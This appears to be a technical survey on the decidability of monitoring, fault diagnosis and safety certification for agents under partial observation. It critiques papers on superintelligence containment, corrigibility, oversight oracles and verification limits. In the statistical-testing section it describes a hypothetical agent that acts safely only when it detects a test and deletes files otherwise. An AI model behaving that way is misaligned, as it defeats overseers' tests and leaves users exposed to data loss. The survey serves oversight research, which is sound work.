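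The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about a given collection of tiles, each with one word on top and one on the bottom. The puzzle is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top as along the bottom. For example, if tile 1 has "a" over "ab" and tile 2 has "ba" over "a", placing tile 1 before tile 2 spells "aba" on both lines. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can solve every such puzzle.

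A hypothetical system secretly chooses the top or the bottom line at the start of each run, where the bottom means that something has gone wrong. It then picks tiles one by one, writing each tile's number in one log and the word from the chosen line in another. Neither log records times. An investigator who sees the numbers 1, 2 and the text "aba" cannot tell which line the system chose. The logs are enough to identify the chosen line in every run if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

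A single log that recorded all these events in order would make the question decidable. In the example, it would show whether the system wrote "a" or "ab" before the number 2. Without the order of events, even a complete set of records can leave the question undecidable.

Tripakis's *Decentralized Observation Problems* gives another example in which the central investigator needs unlimited memory. In good runs, a and b alternate and occur equally often, while bad runs have extra b's at the end. One observer counts the a's and the other counts the b's. The investigator only has to compare the two counts, but these can be arbitrarily large. The question is decidable if each observer sends just one bit and the investigator combines the bits with "and" or "or", though such observers can recognise fewer kinds of bad runs.

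*Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable* (Sengupta and Tripakis, 2002) proved a similar result for observers who must detect a fault within a bounded number of steps. *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Miao, Komenda and colleagues) showed that a condition used to design supervisors in layers or modules is undecidable even for systems with only five kinds of event.

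### Detecting harm after it happens

A monitor that can't prevent harm may still be able to detect it. Researchers study three related properties:

- Diagnosability means that after any fault, the observer eventually learns that it happened.
- Monitorability, for systems that behave randomly, means that a monitor can tell good runs from bad ones with an error as small as desired.
- Opacity means that an observer can never be sure that a secret event has happened. Security researchers usually want this property, but a certifier doesn't want it to hold for harmful events.

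A loss in the backup example is opaque to the monitor, which sees nothing more after a deletion.

Diagnosability is easy to check in a system without probabilities. As with the supervisory observability condition, a program can follow two runs that look alike to the observer, one with a fault and one without, and check whether they could look alike forever. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) shows that this check takes quadratic time, and that in a diagnosable system with n states the observer needs at most about 2n² steps after a fault to detect it.

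*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses a weaker definition of monitorability for such systems. It requires only that, after any observations, some continuation would settle whether the property holds, though that continuation may never occur. Whether a property meets this definition is also decidable.

If the system behaves randomly, a monitor may become very confident without ever being certain. Suppose users report a missing file on 20% of days after a loss, and on 10% of days when nothing is missing. Any finite pattern of reports can occur either way, so a monitor that requires certainty never detects the loss. But over a year, there will be about 73 reports on average if a file is missing and 37 if not. If a monitor raises an alarm at 53 reports, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing a loss are both below 1%.

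Requiring certainty makes the problem harder as well as more restrictive. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux proved in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems* that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an observer will become certain of every fault with probability 1. They also found an error in an earlier polynomial-time method. *Selective Monitoring* (2018) gives a similar PSPACE-completeness result for monitors that must reach a verdict with probability 1.

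Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, showed that the question is easier if the monitor only has to make its error as small as desired. A hidden Markov chain is a system whose state changes at random, with no choices to make, while an observer sees a signal from each state. They proved that a monitor can tell which of two such chains produced a single sequence of signals, with arbitrarily small error, if and only if the total variation distance between the chains' distributions over infinite signal sequences is 1. This distance is the δ of Wan and colleagues' bound, with no limit on the number of observations. A working status light meets the condition, but a stuck one does not, because its δ never rises above 0.8.

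An algorithm can check the condition in polynomial time by solving a series of linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints). To apply this to safety, Kiefer and Sistla split one system into two chains that reproduce its good and bad runs. Monitorability is therefore also decidable in polynomial time, although an earlier paper had claimed it was undecidable.

They also constructed the monitors. One type tracks how much more likely the signals are under one chain than under the other, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. It detects every bad run with probability 1, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen ε. The average number of observations it needs grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). Waiting for green to lead by k is a rule of this type, since increasing k by one divides the error by nine. However, the monitor can need a very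 large number of observations if the two chains produce similar signals.

*Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* proves that checking diagnosability is undecidable for a fixed allowed error ε. The check takes polynomial time if the error must be arbitrarily small, but the problem is undecidable again if the waiting time must also have a uniform limit. *Verification of AA-Diagnosability in Probabilistic Finite Automata is PSPACE-Hard* (2019) reports that checking AA-diagnosability, which is also the name of the polynomial-time property, is PSPACE-hard. Both results can hold only if the two papers define the property differently or P = PSPACE.

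The limit-sure question is undecidable for an agent that has to reach a goal, but the proof relies on the agent being able to choose among infinitely many sequences of actions. A hidden Markov chain involves no choice of actions, so answering the corresponding question for a monitor only requires comparing two fixed distributions.

Detection problems also become harder when a controller makes choices. *Active diagnosis for probabilistic systems* considers a controller that tries to make faults visible, for example by running tests. Deciding whether it can ensure detection with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. In *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes*, Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder (2014) studied how a controller's choices affect the probability that an outside observer learns a secret. All of their questions are decidable if the controller sees the full state, but those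 about the size of this probability are all undecidable if it sees only part of the state.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Without probabilities, does the observer always learn of a fault? | Polynomial time |
| In a random system, does the observer become certain of every fault with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a monitor make its error as small as desired? | Polynomial time |
| Can an observer detect faults with a given error ε? | Undecidable |
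| Can a controller make every fault detectable with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| How likely is a secret to leak if a controller with a partial view makes choices? | Undecidable |

These results all assume that time advances in steps. According to the overview *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026), opacity is also undecidable for general timed automata, which measure time with continuous clocks.

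### Estimating risk during a run

The results in the table concern what a monitor can achieve over all possible runs. During a particular run, the monitor only has to estimate the current risk from the observations so far. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a plane about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The plane's sensors report the vehicle's position with some error, and the monitor has to judge whether to abort the landing.

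If all movements are random with known probabilities, the monitor can keep a single belief and update it with Bayes' rule. Each update takes polynomial time in the number of states. If the model has no probabilities, the monitor can keep the set of possible states, which is just as easy to update. A monitor follows only the set or belief that matches its actual observations, whereas a planner may have to consider every one that could arise.

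Monitoring is harder when random events are combined with unknown choices. Suppose an agent works on one of 30 files, picked at random, and the monitor doesn't know which. For each file, the agent may or may not have a rule of making a backup first. There are 2^30, or about a billion, possible combinations of rules, and each leads to a different belief. Junges and colleagues prove that a monitor may have to track 2^n beliefs in a world with only 2n + 1 states. None is an average of the others, so the monitor can't replace them with a smaller collection that covers the same range.

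In the example with 30 files, the monitor could assume the worst case, that the agent has made no backups. But Junges and colleagues construct worlds in which the monitor can't safely drop any belief, because any one of them might turn out to carry the highest risk after later observations. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe, because the monitor might then assign zero probability to what it observes next, and its estimate could be wrong by any amount.

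There is a way to avoid the exponential growth if the monitor keeps the whole sequence of observations instead of a set of beliefs:

1. Make one copy of the model for each step so far.
2. Whenever a simulated run disagrees with an actual observation, send it back to the start. The runs that reach the end are then exactly those that match the observations.
3. From each final state, add a step that leads to "harm" with a probability equal to that state's risk.
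4. Use a linear program to find the choices that make "harm" most likely.

This takes polynomial time, and Junges and colleagues prove that the problem is P-complete. The model grows with every observation, but their software usually returned a result in well under a second.

The result is a worst-case estimate over everything the watched agent might have chosen, and it can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the agent decided whether to make the backup, and the monitor then sees ten green readings. If a fair coin had made the decision, the chance that there is no backup would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. But the worst case includes the agent choosing not to make one, in which case there is certainly no backup and the ten green readings were a very unlikely coincidence. The worst-case risk of a deletion is therefore still 100%, and no number of green readings from a noisy light can reduce it.

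Wan and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem because it limits how often the monitor makes a mistake, rather than estimating the risk after particular readings. If the monitor allows a deletion only once green leads by ten, it will wrongly allow a deletion in at most 1 in 3.5 billion runs without a backup, whatever the agent's reason for not making one.

Both approaches need a sound model of the sensors. If engineers have to learn the model from data, they can build in a margin for error. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a cautious monitor as one whose risk estimates are never lower than those of an ideal monitor with the same observations. Because the monitor may also have to run on a small device, *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) represents it as a small finite automaton, which needs little memory and is easier to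 verify.

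## Proofs that treat the AI agent as an arbitrary program

A better sensor lets a monitor separate more of the cases that matter, but several papers on AI safety argue that certification would fail even if the certifier could see everything, including the agent's complete code and the state of the world. They treat the agent as an arbitrary program with unlimited memory and rely on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem is correct, but some of the papers draw conclusions from it that do not follow.

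### From halting to harm

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2021, extend this from halting to harm. For the backup agent, their argument goes as follows:

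1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write an agent that first runs T on I in isolation, where T can't touch any files, and then deletes a file that has no backup.
3. If T halts, the agent goes on to delete the file and loses data. If T runs forever, the agent never deletes anything.
4. An algorithm that could tell, for every agent, whether it ever loses data could therefore also tell whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do this for every T and I.

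Rice's theorem applies to many more properties than harm. Let P be any set of input-output behaviours, where a behaviour may include giving no output for some inputs. If some programs have a behaviour in P and others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is in P.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the proof in an appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. It uses the same trick. The proof starts with a silent program, which never outputs anything, and a program q, chosen so that exactly one of the two has a behaviour in P. It then constructs a new program that runs T on I and, if T halts, runs q on the new program's input. The new program behaves like q if T halts and like the silent program if it doesn't, so deciding whether its behaviour is in P would reveal whether T halts.

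Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that the theorem applies only to what a program computes, not to how it is written or how fast it runs. Some properties of that second kind are easy to check, such as whether a program halts on a given input within 1,000 steps. Fox accepts that harm is undecidable if it depends on outputs alone. But a program might also leak a secret by writing it to memory and then erasing it, and Fox considers it an open question whether an algorithm could identify the programs that never leak anything.

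The four-step argument also shows, without Rice's theorem, that it is undecidable whether an agent leaks a secret in this way. If the agent in step 2 writes the secret to memory instead of performing the deletion, and running T can't produce the secret by accident, then the agent leaks the secret exactly when T halts.

### Harm can be confirmed, but safety cannot

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, distinguishes detecting harm from confirming safety, although both are called "undecidable". If a program does harm on a given input, running it on that input for long enough will reveal the harm. But no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A similar asymmetry holds for POMDPs, where a search will eventually show that no plan can meet a safety requirement if none can.

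One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and does harm if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but only a proof of the conjecture would certify the program.

Usefulness is harder to certify than safety. Suppose an agent must eventually answer every request. An observer can't confirm that it will, because there is always another request to come, or that it won't, because an agent that has not answered yet may just be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that no other method can confirm either outcome in general.

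### Containment

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human. Their proof that harm is undecidable is sound. The theorem covers all programs and inputs, and it doesn't depend on hidden information, since the hypothetical checker knows the program and its entire input.

The paper's conclusion about containment is narrower than its title suggests. The paper defines a machine as containable only if a control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks every deletion would prevent all data loss, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless deletions. The theorem does not rule out strategies that prevent harm but also block some harmless actions.

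These proofs also assume that a superintelligent program can run any other program and has some harmful operation available, and they depend on both assumptions. For example, an interpreter without permission to delete files can run any program but will never delete a file.

### Overseers, oracles and short runs

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent that accepts correction and shutdown in a partially observable world, then considers what happens if attackers rewrite it. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent has a positive probability of ever behaving catastrophically. The proof is correct and again uses an agent that misbehaves if some program halts. The result doesn't depend on partial observability, because the proof uses a dummy environment with nothing to observe.

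Nayebi's "oversight-oracle barrier" concerns overseers that have an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question in some class, possibly including questions that no algorithm can answer. An overseer with an oracle for the halting problem could determine whether any ordinary program ever does harm. Nayebi shows that the overseer cannot always do this if the agent can use the same oracle, because the oracle cannot always determine whether a program that uses it halts.

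The barrier therefore depends on giving the agent the same extra power as its overseer. Nayebi applies it to proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. But by Nayebi's own classification, an ordinary algorithm can check the transcript of a debate. An oracle for questions that an algorithm can already answer adds no power, so in this case the barrier is the same as the first theorem. Nayebi also misclassifies the problem by placing it in a class called Π(k+1). The formula in the proof describes the agents that never misbehave, so the problem itself belongs in Σ(k+1). With no oracle, Nayebi's version would mean that a certifier could confirm safety but not harm, when the reverse is true. This error does not affect the conclusion that the problem is undecidable.

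Nayebi also states that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of catastrophe within H steps is exactly zero. The algorithm runs the agent many times, adds noise to the results to protect users' privacy, and answers "safe" if the average is below 1/4. This can't establish a probability of zero, because a backup agent that acts on a single reading of the light would pass even though it loses data in 10% of runs.

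A better algorithm is unlikely to make Nayebi's claim true. Consider an agent that sets 60 yes/no variables by flipping coins and does harm if and only if they make a given formula true. The probability of harm is zero exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. An algorithm with the claimed guarantee would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which most theorists think is impossible. If only one assignment makes the formula true, the agent does harm in about one run in 10^18, which is too rare for any realistic number of tests to find.

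### Self-modification and complexity

Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can certify a truly general AI system, whether it stays fixed or rewrites itself. For fixed systems, the argument starts from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that certifying one agent on one real computer is decidable, because the computer is finite and a certifier could in principle check every state, though this may take far too long. To extend the argument to finite computers, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. This theorem is an obstacle only for a certifier who wants one guarantee that covers all possible finite computers.

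Gumbau Mezquita models self-rewriting systems using an update rule that turns each program into a new one. Gumbau Mezquita correctly applies Rice's theorem to show that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as compliant or non-compliant. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be compliant will remain so.

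The theorem does not imply that the question remains undecidable for a program known to be compliant. Suppose the update replaces every program with the silent one, which the theorem assumes violates the requirement. This update meets the theorem's conditions and makes every compliant program non-compliant, so the answer for a program known to be compliant is always "no". The only undecidable part is whether the original program complied.

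Partial observation plays some part in another of Gumbau Mezquita's results, about verifiers that examine a program's behaviour only on a fixed set of inputs. Such a verifier cannot detect an update that changes only what the program does on other inputs. This is a real weakness of testing, but Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in extending it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because a verifier can also analyse the code. If a program contains no deletion command and has no way to create one, the verifier can establish that it will not delete anything on any input.

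*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) bases its argument on the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any sound formal system there is a number n such that the system can't prove K(x) > n for any particular string x. If it could, a program shorter than n bits could search through the system's proofs for such a string and output it, which would contradict K(x) > n.

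Hasan applies this to complete records of single interactions, each made up of an input, an output and a policy. The theorem covers these records rather than whole agents, and the verifier has access to everything in them. It shows that for large n, no formal system can prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n", because it cannot prove that K(x) > n. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all the compliant records above a given complexity, but the theorem does not show that compliance is hard to prove. For example, if the policy requires the output to start with a 0, a verifier can check any record by reading one bit, however complex the rest is.

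Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but this advice conflicts with the conclusion, which would rule out such proofs for some complex records in any fixed system.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), similarly uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

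### Agents built to be checked

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but a certifier needs much less than that. A company usually wants approval for one agent, which it can design with certification in mind, and the certifier can refuse any agent that is too hard to check.

Pérez-Acle makes this precise. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the set of programs that the certifier is obliged to admit. The certifier needs a set A of admitted programs such that

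O ⊆ A ⊆ P

If an algorithm can decide membership of A, the certifier can always give an answer and never admits an unsafe program. For the backup problem, A could contain every finite-state controller with at most 100 memory nodes and a loss rate of at most 1%. The certifier can check membership by solving the linear equations for a known controller.

Engineers already use this approach. The eBPF verifier allows an extension into an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a machine-checkable proof of its safety.

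The drawback is that the certifier rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that for any sound set of rules n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and does harm if it finds one. Because the rules are sound, no such certificate exists, so the program never does harm.

Hard cases seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of those whose safety could be determined, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, 30% did no harm in their first 8 steps, but every unsafe program of any length did harm within 128 steps. These rates do not carry over to AI agents, because AI agents are not short random programs.

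*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents from a finite set of components that have been proved safe, using a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve safety. Designers can build infinitely many agents this way, and all of them are safe. The hard part is finding ways to combine components that preserve safety, because agents that are safe separately may do harm together.

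Melo and colleagues also note that an ordinary neural network always halts, since it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a certifier can in principle check all 2^L of them. Because there are about 10^30 possible inputs at 100 bits, Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. A "judge" program replaces any output that breaks the rules with a harmless default. The combined system's output then always passes the judge's check, whatever the network does.

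### Whether developers would accept the restriction

Nayebi doubts that people would restrict themselves to a class of agents that an algorithm can check. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. They expect people to want its help with problems such as epidemics and climate change, and they argue that providing this help would require general-purpose programming languages and detailed information about the world. The objection already partly applies to agents that write and run their own code. The neural network inside such an agent always halts, but the code it writes may not, and limiting the agent to code that the certifier can check will make it less useful.

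These are predictions about what developers will accept, and no theorem supports them. Developers of kernel extensions accept a strict verifier. Developers can also restrict the agent's tools instead of the agent itself. The agent can then run any computation, but every deletion has to pass through a small component that the certifier can check. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the certifier no longer has to predict what the agent will do.

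Partial observation is still an obstacle. A judge for the backup agent can observe the status light and the agent's commands, but not whether the backup exists. It can therefore enforce the rule "no deletion until green leads by three", but not the rule "no deletion without a backup". In practice, missing information may be a more serious problem for this kind of certification than undecidability.

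### Runs with a time limit

A time limit also removes the undecidability. A checker can find out whether a program does harm within T steps on a given input by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit, and the other seven were wrong at every limit.

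A similar argument shows that a checker needs more than roughly m bits of memory to be right about every program with m bits of memory. Results in cryptography also show limits on what a monitor can detect when it has less computing power than the agent it watches.

One run in a sandbox is enough only if the program and its input leave nothing to chance. The backup agent's result depends on random errors in the light, so a certifier has to run it many times. Suppose the true loss rate within the time limit is p, and the certifier observes a rate of p̂ in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error:

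Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To estimate the rate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, the certifier sets ε = 0.01 and requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.01. This gives n ≥ ln(200) / 0.0002, or about 26,500 runs. This number does not depend on the size of the agent or its world, so the method works even for models with too many states to list.

If no run ends in a loss, the certifier can establish a tighter bound on the loss rate with fewer runs. An agent with loss rate p completes n runs without a loss with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So after n runs without a loss, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that the loss rate is at most about 3/n.

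| What the test shows | Confidence | Runs | Time on 1,000 computers, at one hour per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss rate to within 1 percentage point | 99% | about 26,500 | 27 hours |
| A loss rate below 1%, if there are no losses | 95% | 299 | 1 hour |
| A loss rate below 0.1%, if there are no losses | 95% | 2,995 | 3 hours |
| A loss rate below one in a million, if there are no losses | 95% | about 3 million | 125 days |

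Good agents can fail these tests. The controller that waits for a lead of three loses data in only 1 run in 730, but it has a 34% chance of at least one loss in 299 runs. Repeating the test until the agent passes would undermine the guarantee, because an agent with a loss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### What a clean test record depends on

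The tester has to be able to see the losses. The backup agent's monitor can't detect a loss that has already happened, so a tester with the same view would record none. Testers can avoid this by setting up the files themselves, so they know which ones have backups. If they notice only half of the losses, n runs without a recorded loss support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

The test conditions also have to match those of real use. If a light is wrong more often in use than in testing, the result is too optimistic. The result covers only runs of the tested length. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of programs in which each version passes every test so far and fails on the next input.

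Finally, the agent has to behave the same way in tests and in use. An agent could wait for a lead of three whenever it detects a test and delete files immediately at all other times. It would probably pass the 299-run test about as often as an honest agent, but the bound of 3/n would not apply to its behaviour in use.

Partial observation can help the certifier here, because an agent can treat tests differently only if something it observes distinguishes them from real tasks. If the company picks real tasks at random and runs the agent on exact copies of the files, with the same tools and the same unreliable light, the agent cannot tell which tasks are tests.

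## Proofs that informative observations make the problem easier

Many hardness proofs depend on worlds that hide almost everything from the agent. Golowich and colleagues criticized Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's simpler construction, which proves NP-hardness, because its agent gets no observations about the hidden state. Real sensors usually provide some information. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning for runs with a time limit becomes much easier if every observation is informative enough and a small error is acceptable.

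The condition restricts only the sensors, and the world may change in any way. This is useful to engineers, who can often add or improve a sensor but cannot change how often disks fail.

### Measuring how informative a sensor is

An agent with belief b expects to see observation z with probability Σₛ b(s) · O(z | s). Write Ob for this distribution over observations. A sensor is γ-observable if, for every two beliefs b and b′,

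‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In other words, two agents that disagree about the state must also disagree, at least γ times as much, about what they will see next.

Suppose two agents believe that the backup is present with probabilities p and q. Their beliefs differ by 2|p − q|. The first agent expects a green light with probability 0.1 + 0.8p and the second with probability 0.1 + 0.8q, so their predictions differ by 0.8 × 2|p − q|. The backup light therefore has γ = 0.8. With only two states, γ equals the distance δ that limits monitors. γ would be 0.1 for a light that is wrong in 45% of readings, and 0 for a disconnected light.

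It is not enough for every two states to look different. Suppose a server has four possible configurations, and a display shows one of two colours at random in each:

| Configuration | Is there a backup? | Possible colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Red, green |
| 2 | Yes | Blue, yellow |
| 3 | No | Red, blue |
| 4 | No | Green, yellow |

No two configurations share more than one colour. But an agent expects each colour with probability 1/4 whether it considers configurations 1 and 2 equally likely or configurations 3 and 4 equally likely, so the display has γ = 0. If all four configurations are equally likely, one reading gives no evidence about the backup.

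Golowich and colleagues used mixtures like these to hide a clause of a logical formula from the agent. Their argument works if the state is drawn again at each step from the two that represent the clause, since repeated readings would otherwise identify the clause. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then always find a plan within a very small error of optimal, even though any two states produce quite different observations.

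### Forgetting the starting point

A filter is the rule that updates a belief. A filter is stable if two agents that start with different beliefs come to agree after seeing the same actions and observations.

For example, suppose there is a backup. One agent knows this, while another starts out giving it a 50% chance. The second agent's belief that the backup is absent averages 18% after one reading of the light, 5.1% after three, 1.5% after five and 0.1% after ten. The agents' beliefs move closer only on average, because a red first reading would raise the second agent's belief that the backup is absent from 50% to 90%.

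The general proof measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Two things happen at each step:

1. The world changes. This never increases the divergence between the two beliefs, because both agents apply the same transition probabilities.
2. The agents see an observation. On average, this reduces the divergence between their beliefs by exactly the divergence between their predictions of the observation.

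If the sensor is γ-observable, agents with different beliefs make different predictions, so each observation brings their beliefs closer together on average. Even-Dar and colleagues used this argument in 2007, but it guarantees only that the disagreement falls to ε after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε. Planning for H steps requires a disagreement far smaller than 1/H, so the agent would have to remember more steps than the run contains.

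Golowich and colleagues proved that the disagreement in fact shrinks exponentially. With S states, its average after t steps is at most

4S · (1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰)^t

For γ = 0.8, this bound takes about 1.9 trillion steps to halve, although ten readings of the backup light are enough in practice. The large constant comes from the method of proof.

### Planning with a short memory

If old information hardly affects the current belief, an agent can discard it. The planning algorithm does this as follows:

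1. Choose a window length L.
2. For every possible sequence of the last L actions and observations, compute an approximate belief. Start from equal probabilities for all states L steps ago, and update with Bayes' rule.
3. Work backwards from the last step. For each sequence, use the approximate belief to calculate which action has the best expected result, given the values already computed for the following step.
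4. Store the best action for each sequence. During a run, the agent looks up its last L actions and observations.

With O observations and A actions, there are (OA)^L sequences to consider at each step. Filter stability guarantees that a window of length C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴ keeps the policy within ε of the best possible, for some constant C, so the running time is about

H · (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

For fixed γ and ε, this is quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent grows with the logarithm of the model's size. When K = 1,000, K^(log₂ K) is about 10^30 steps, while 2^K is about 10^301.

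The constant C makes the guarantee useless at practical sizes. With the value from the proof, the window for any run of fewer than a trillion steps is longer than the run itself, so the algorithm would have to consider every possible history. An engineer can still try a much shorter window, which produces a finite-state controller. If the model is small enough, solving the linear equations for a known controller gives its exact risk. For example, a backup agent that acts as soon as its last three readings agree loses data in about 1 run in 300, compared with 1 in 730 for an agent that waits for a lead of three.

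### Guessing the state from one observation

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replaced γ-observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. A decoder is a rule, possibly random, that guesses the state from one observation. Let D(s | z) be the probability that it guesses s after seeing z. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some decoder satisfies

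Σ_z O(z | s) · D(s | z) ≥ ρ for every state s

so that whatever the true state is, the guess is right with probability at least ρ. For the backup light, the best decoder guesses "present" after green and "absent" after red, which gives ρ = 0.9. The four-colour display has ρ = 0.5 despite having γ = 0, because each colour leaves two configurations to choose between. Even a disconnected sensor has ρ = 1/S, since the decoder can guess at random, so the condition is useful only if ρ is much larger than that.

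If an agent knew that a particular guess about the state was right, it could forget everything before that guess and update its belief from that state using only the later actions and observations. Among enough recent guesses, at least one is very likely to be right. For the backup light, the chance that the last six guesses are all wrong is one in a million.

The agent doesn't know which guesses were right, but it can keep track of the possibilities:

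1. For each number q from 0 to L − 1, suppose that the last reliable guess was q steps ago. The recent actions and observations then determine the current belief.
2. Store the probability of each q. These L numbers contain everything the agent needs from before the window.
3. Average the L beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, to get the current belief.
4. Round the L probabilities to a grid, so that there are finitely many cases, and plan backwards from the last step as before.

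The proof counts only some of the correct guesses as reliable, chosen at random so that one occurs with probability ρ/2 at each step whatever the state is. A window of length (2/ρ) · ln(4H²/ε) is then enough. For the light, with runs of 100 steps and an error of 0.01, this is 34 steps. The full algorithm takes at most about

(C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

steps for constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input.

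The theorem describes how the running time grows, but the shorter window does not yet make the algorithm practical. With two states, two observations and three actions, there are about 10^77 histories of 100 steps, while the bound on the number of rounded cases is above 10^300, so simple enumeration is faster at this size.

Dobson and colleagues also proved that every γ-observable sensor is ρ-decodable with ρ at least γ²/9. Decodability therefore covers all the cases that Golowich and colleagues covered, as well as others in which the filter forgets slowly or never.

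A certifier can compute the best ρ in polynomial time with a linear program, because all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, ρ and the probabilities D(s | z). Computing the best γ is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues prove this by turning any graph into a sensor whose γ measures how few connections join the two parts when the graph is divided, relative to the sizes of the parts. Finding the best such division is a well-known NP-hard problem.

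Both numbers can be small in large systems. Suppose each of 60 files has its own light, and the agent sees all the lights at once. The best decoder identifies the state of all 60 backups with probability 0.9^60, or about 0.0018. γ is at most 0.8^60, or about 1.5 in a million, because the lights give almost no evidence about whether the number of missing backups is even or odd. Few safety requirements depend on whether that number is even or odd, but the definition of γ covers every pair of beliefs. Even a quasipolynomial algorithm would be far too slow for this model unless an engineer first split it by file.

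### Safety problems that remain hard

Golowich and colleagues also showed that their running time is close to the best possible, using a problem about avoiding failure. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula whose clauses each contain at most three variables. As in Lusena and colleagues' construction for an agent that observes nothing, the agent faces a long series of trials, but it now has a sensor. Suppose the formula has 400 variables and γ = 1/4. Each trial then goes as follows:

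1. The world secretly picks a clause at random.
2. The agent sets the variables in blocks of ten, which takes 40 steps.
3. After each step, the sensor shows the true state, including the secret clause, with probability 1/4. Otherwise it shows a random state, and the agent can't tell which has happened.
4. If the agent's values leave the clause false, the world records a permanent failure.

The reward is 1 if no failure has been recorded by the end and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is therefore its probability of never failing, which makes this a safety problem with a time limit.

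As before, the agent never fails if it can repeat a satisfying assignment. If none exists, it has to rely on the sensor to find out which clause matters. But in about one of every 100,000 trials, every reading is random, and the agent does no better than it would without a sensor. With enough trials, its chance of never failing drops below 1/2. An algorithm that could estimate the best safety probability to within 0.1 could therefore solve 3-SAT.

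For a general formula with n variables, the agent sets the variables in blocks of about √(γn). Larger blocks leave fewer chances for an informative reading but require more actions. With this block size, the model's size K (the largest of its numbers of states, actions, observations and steps) is at most a polynomial in n times e^(2√(γn)). For fixed γ, log K therefore grows only as fast as √n.

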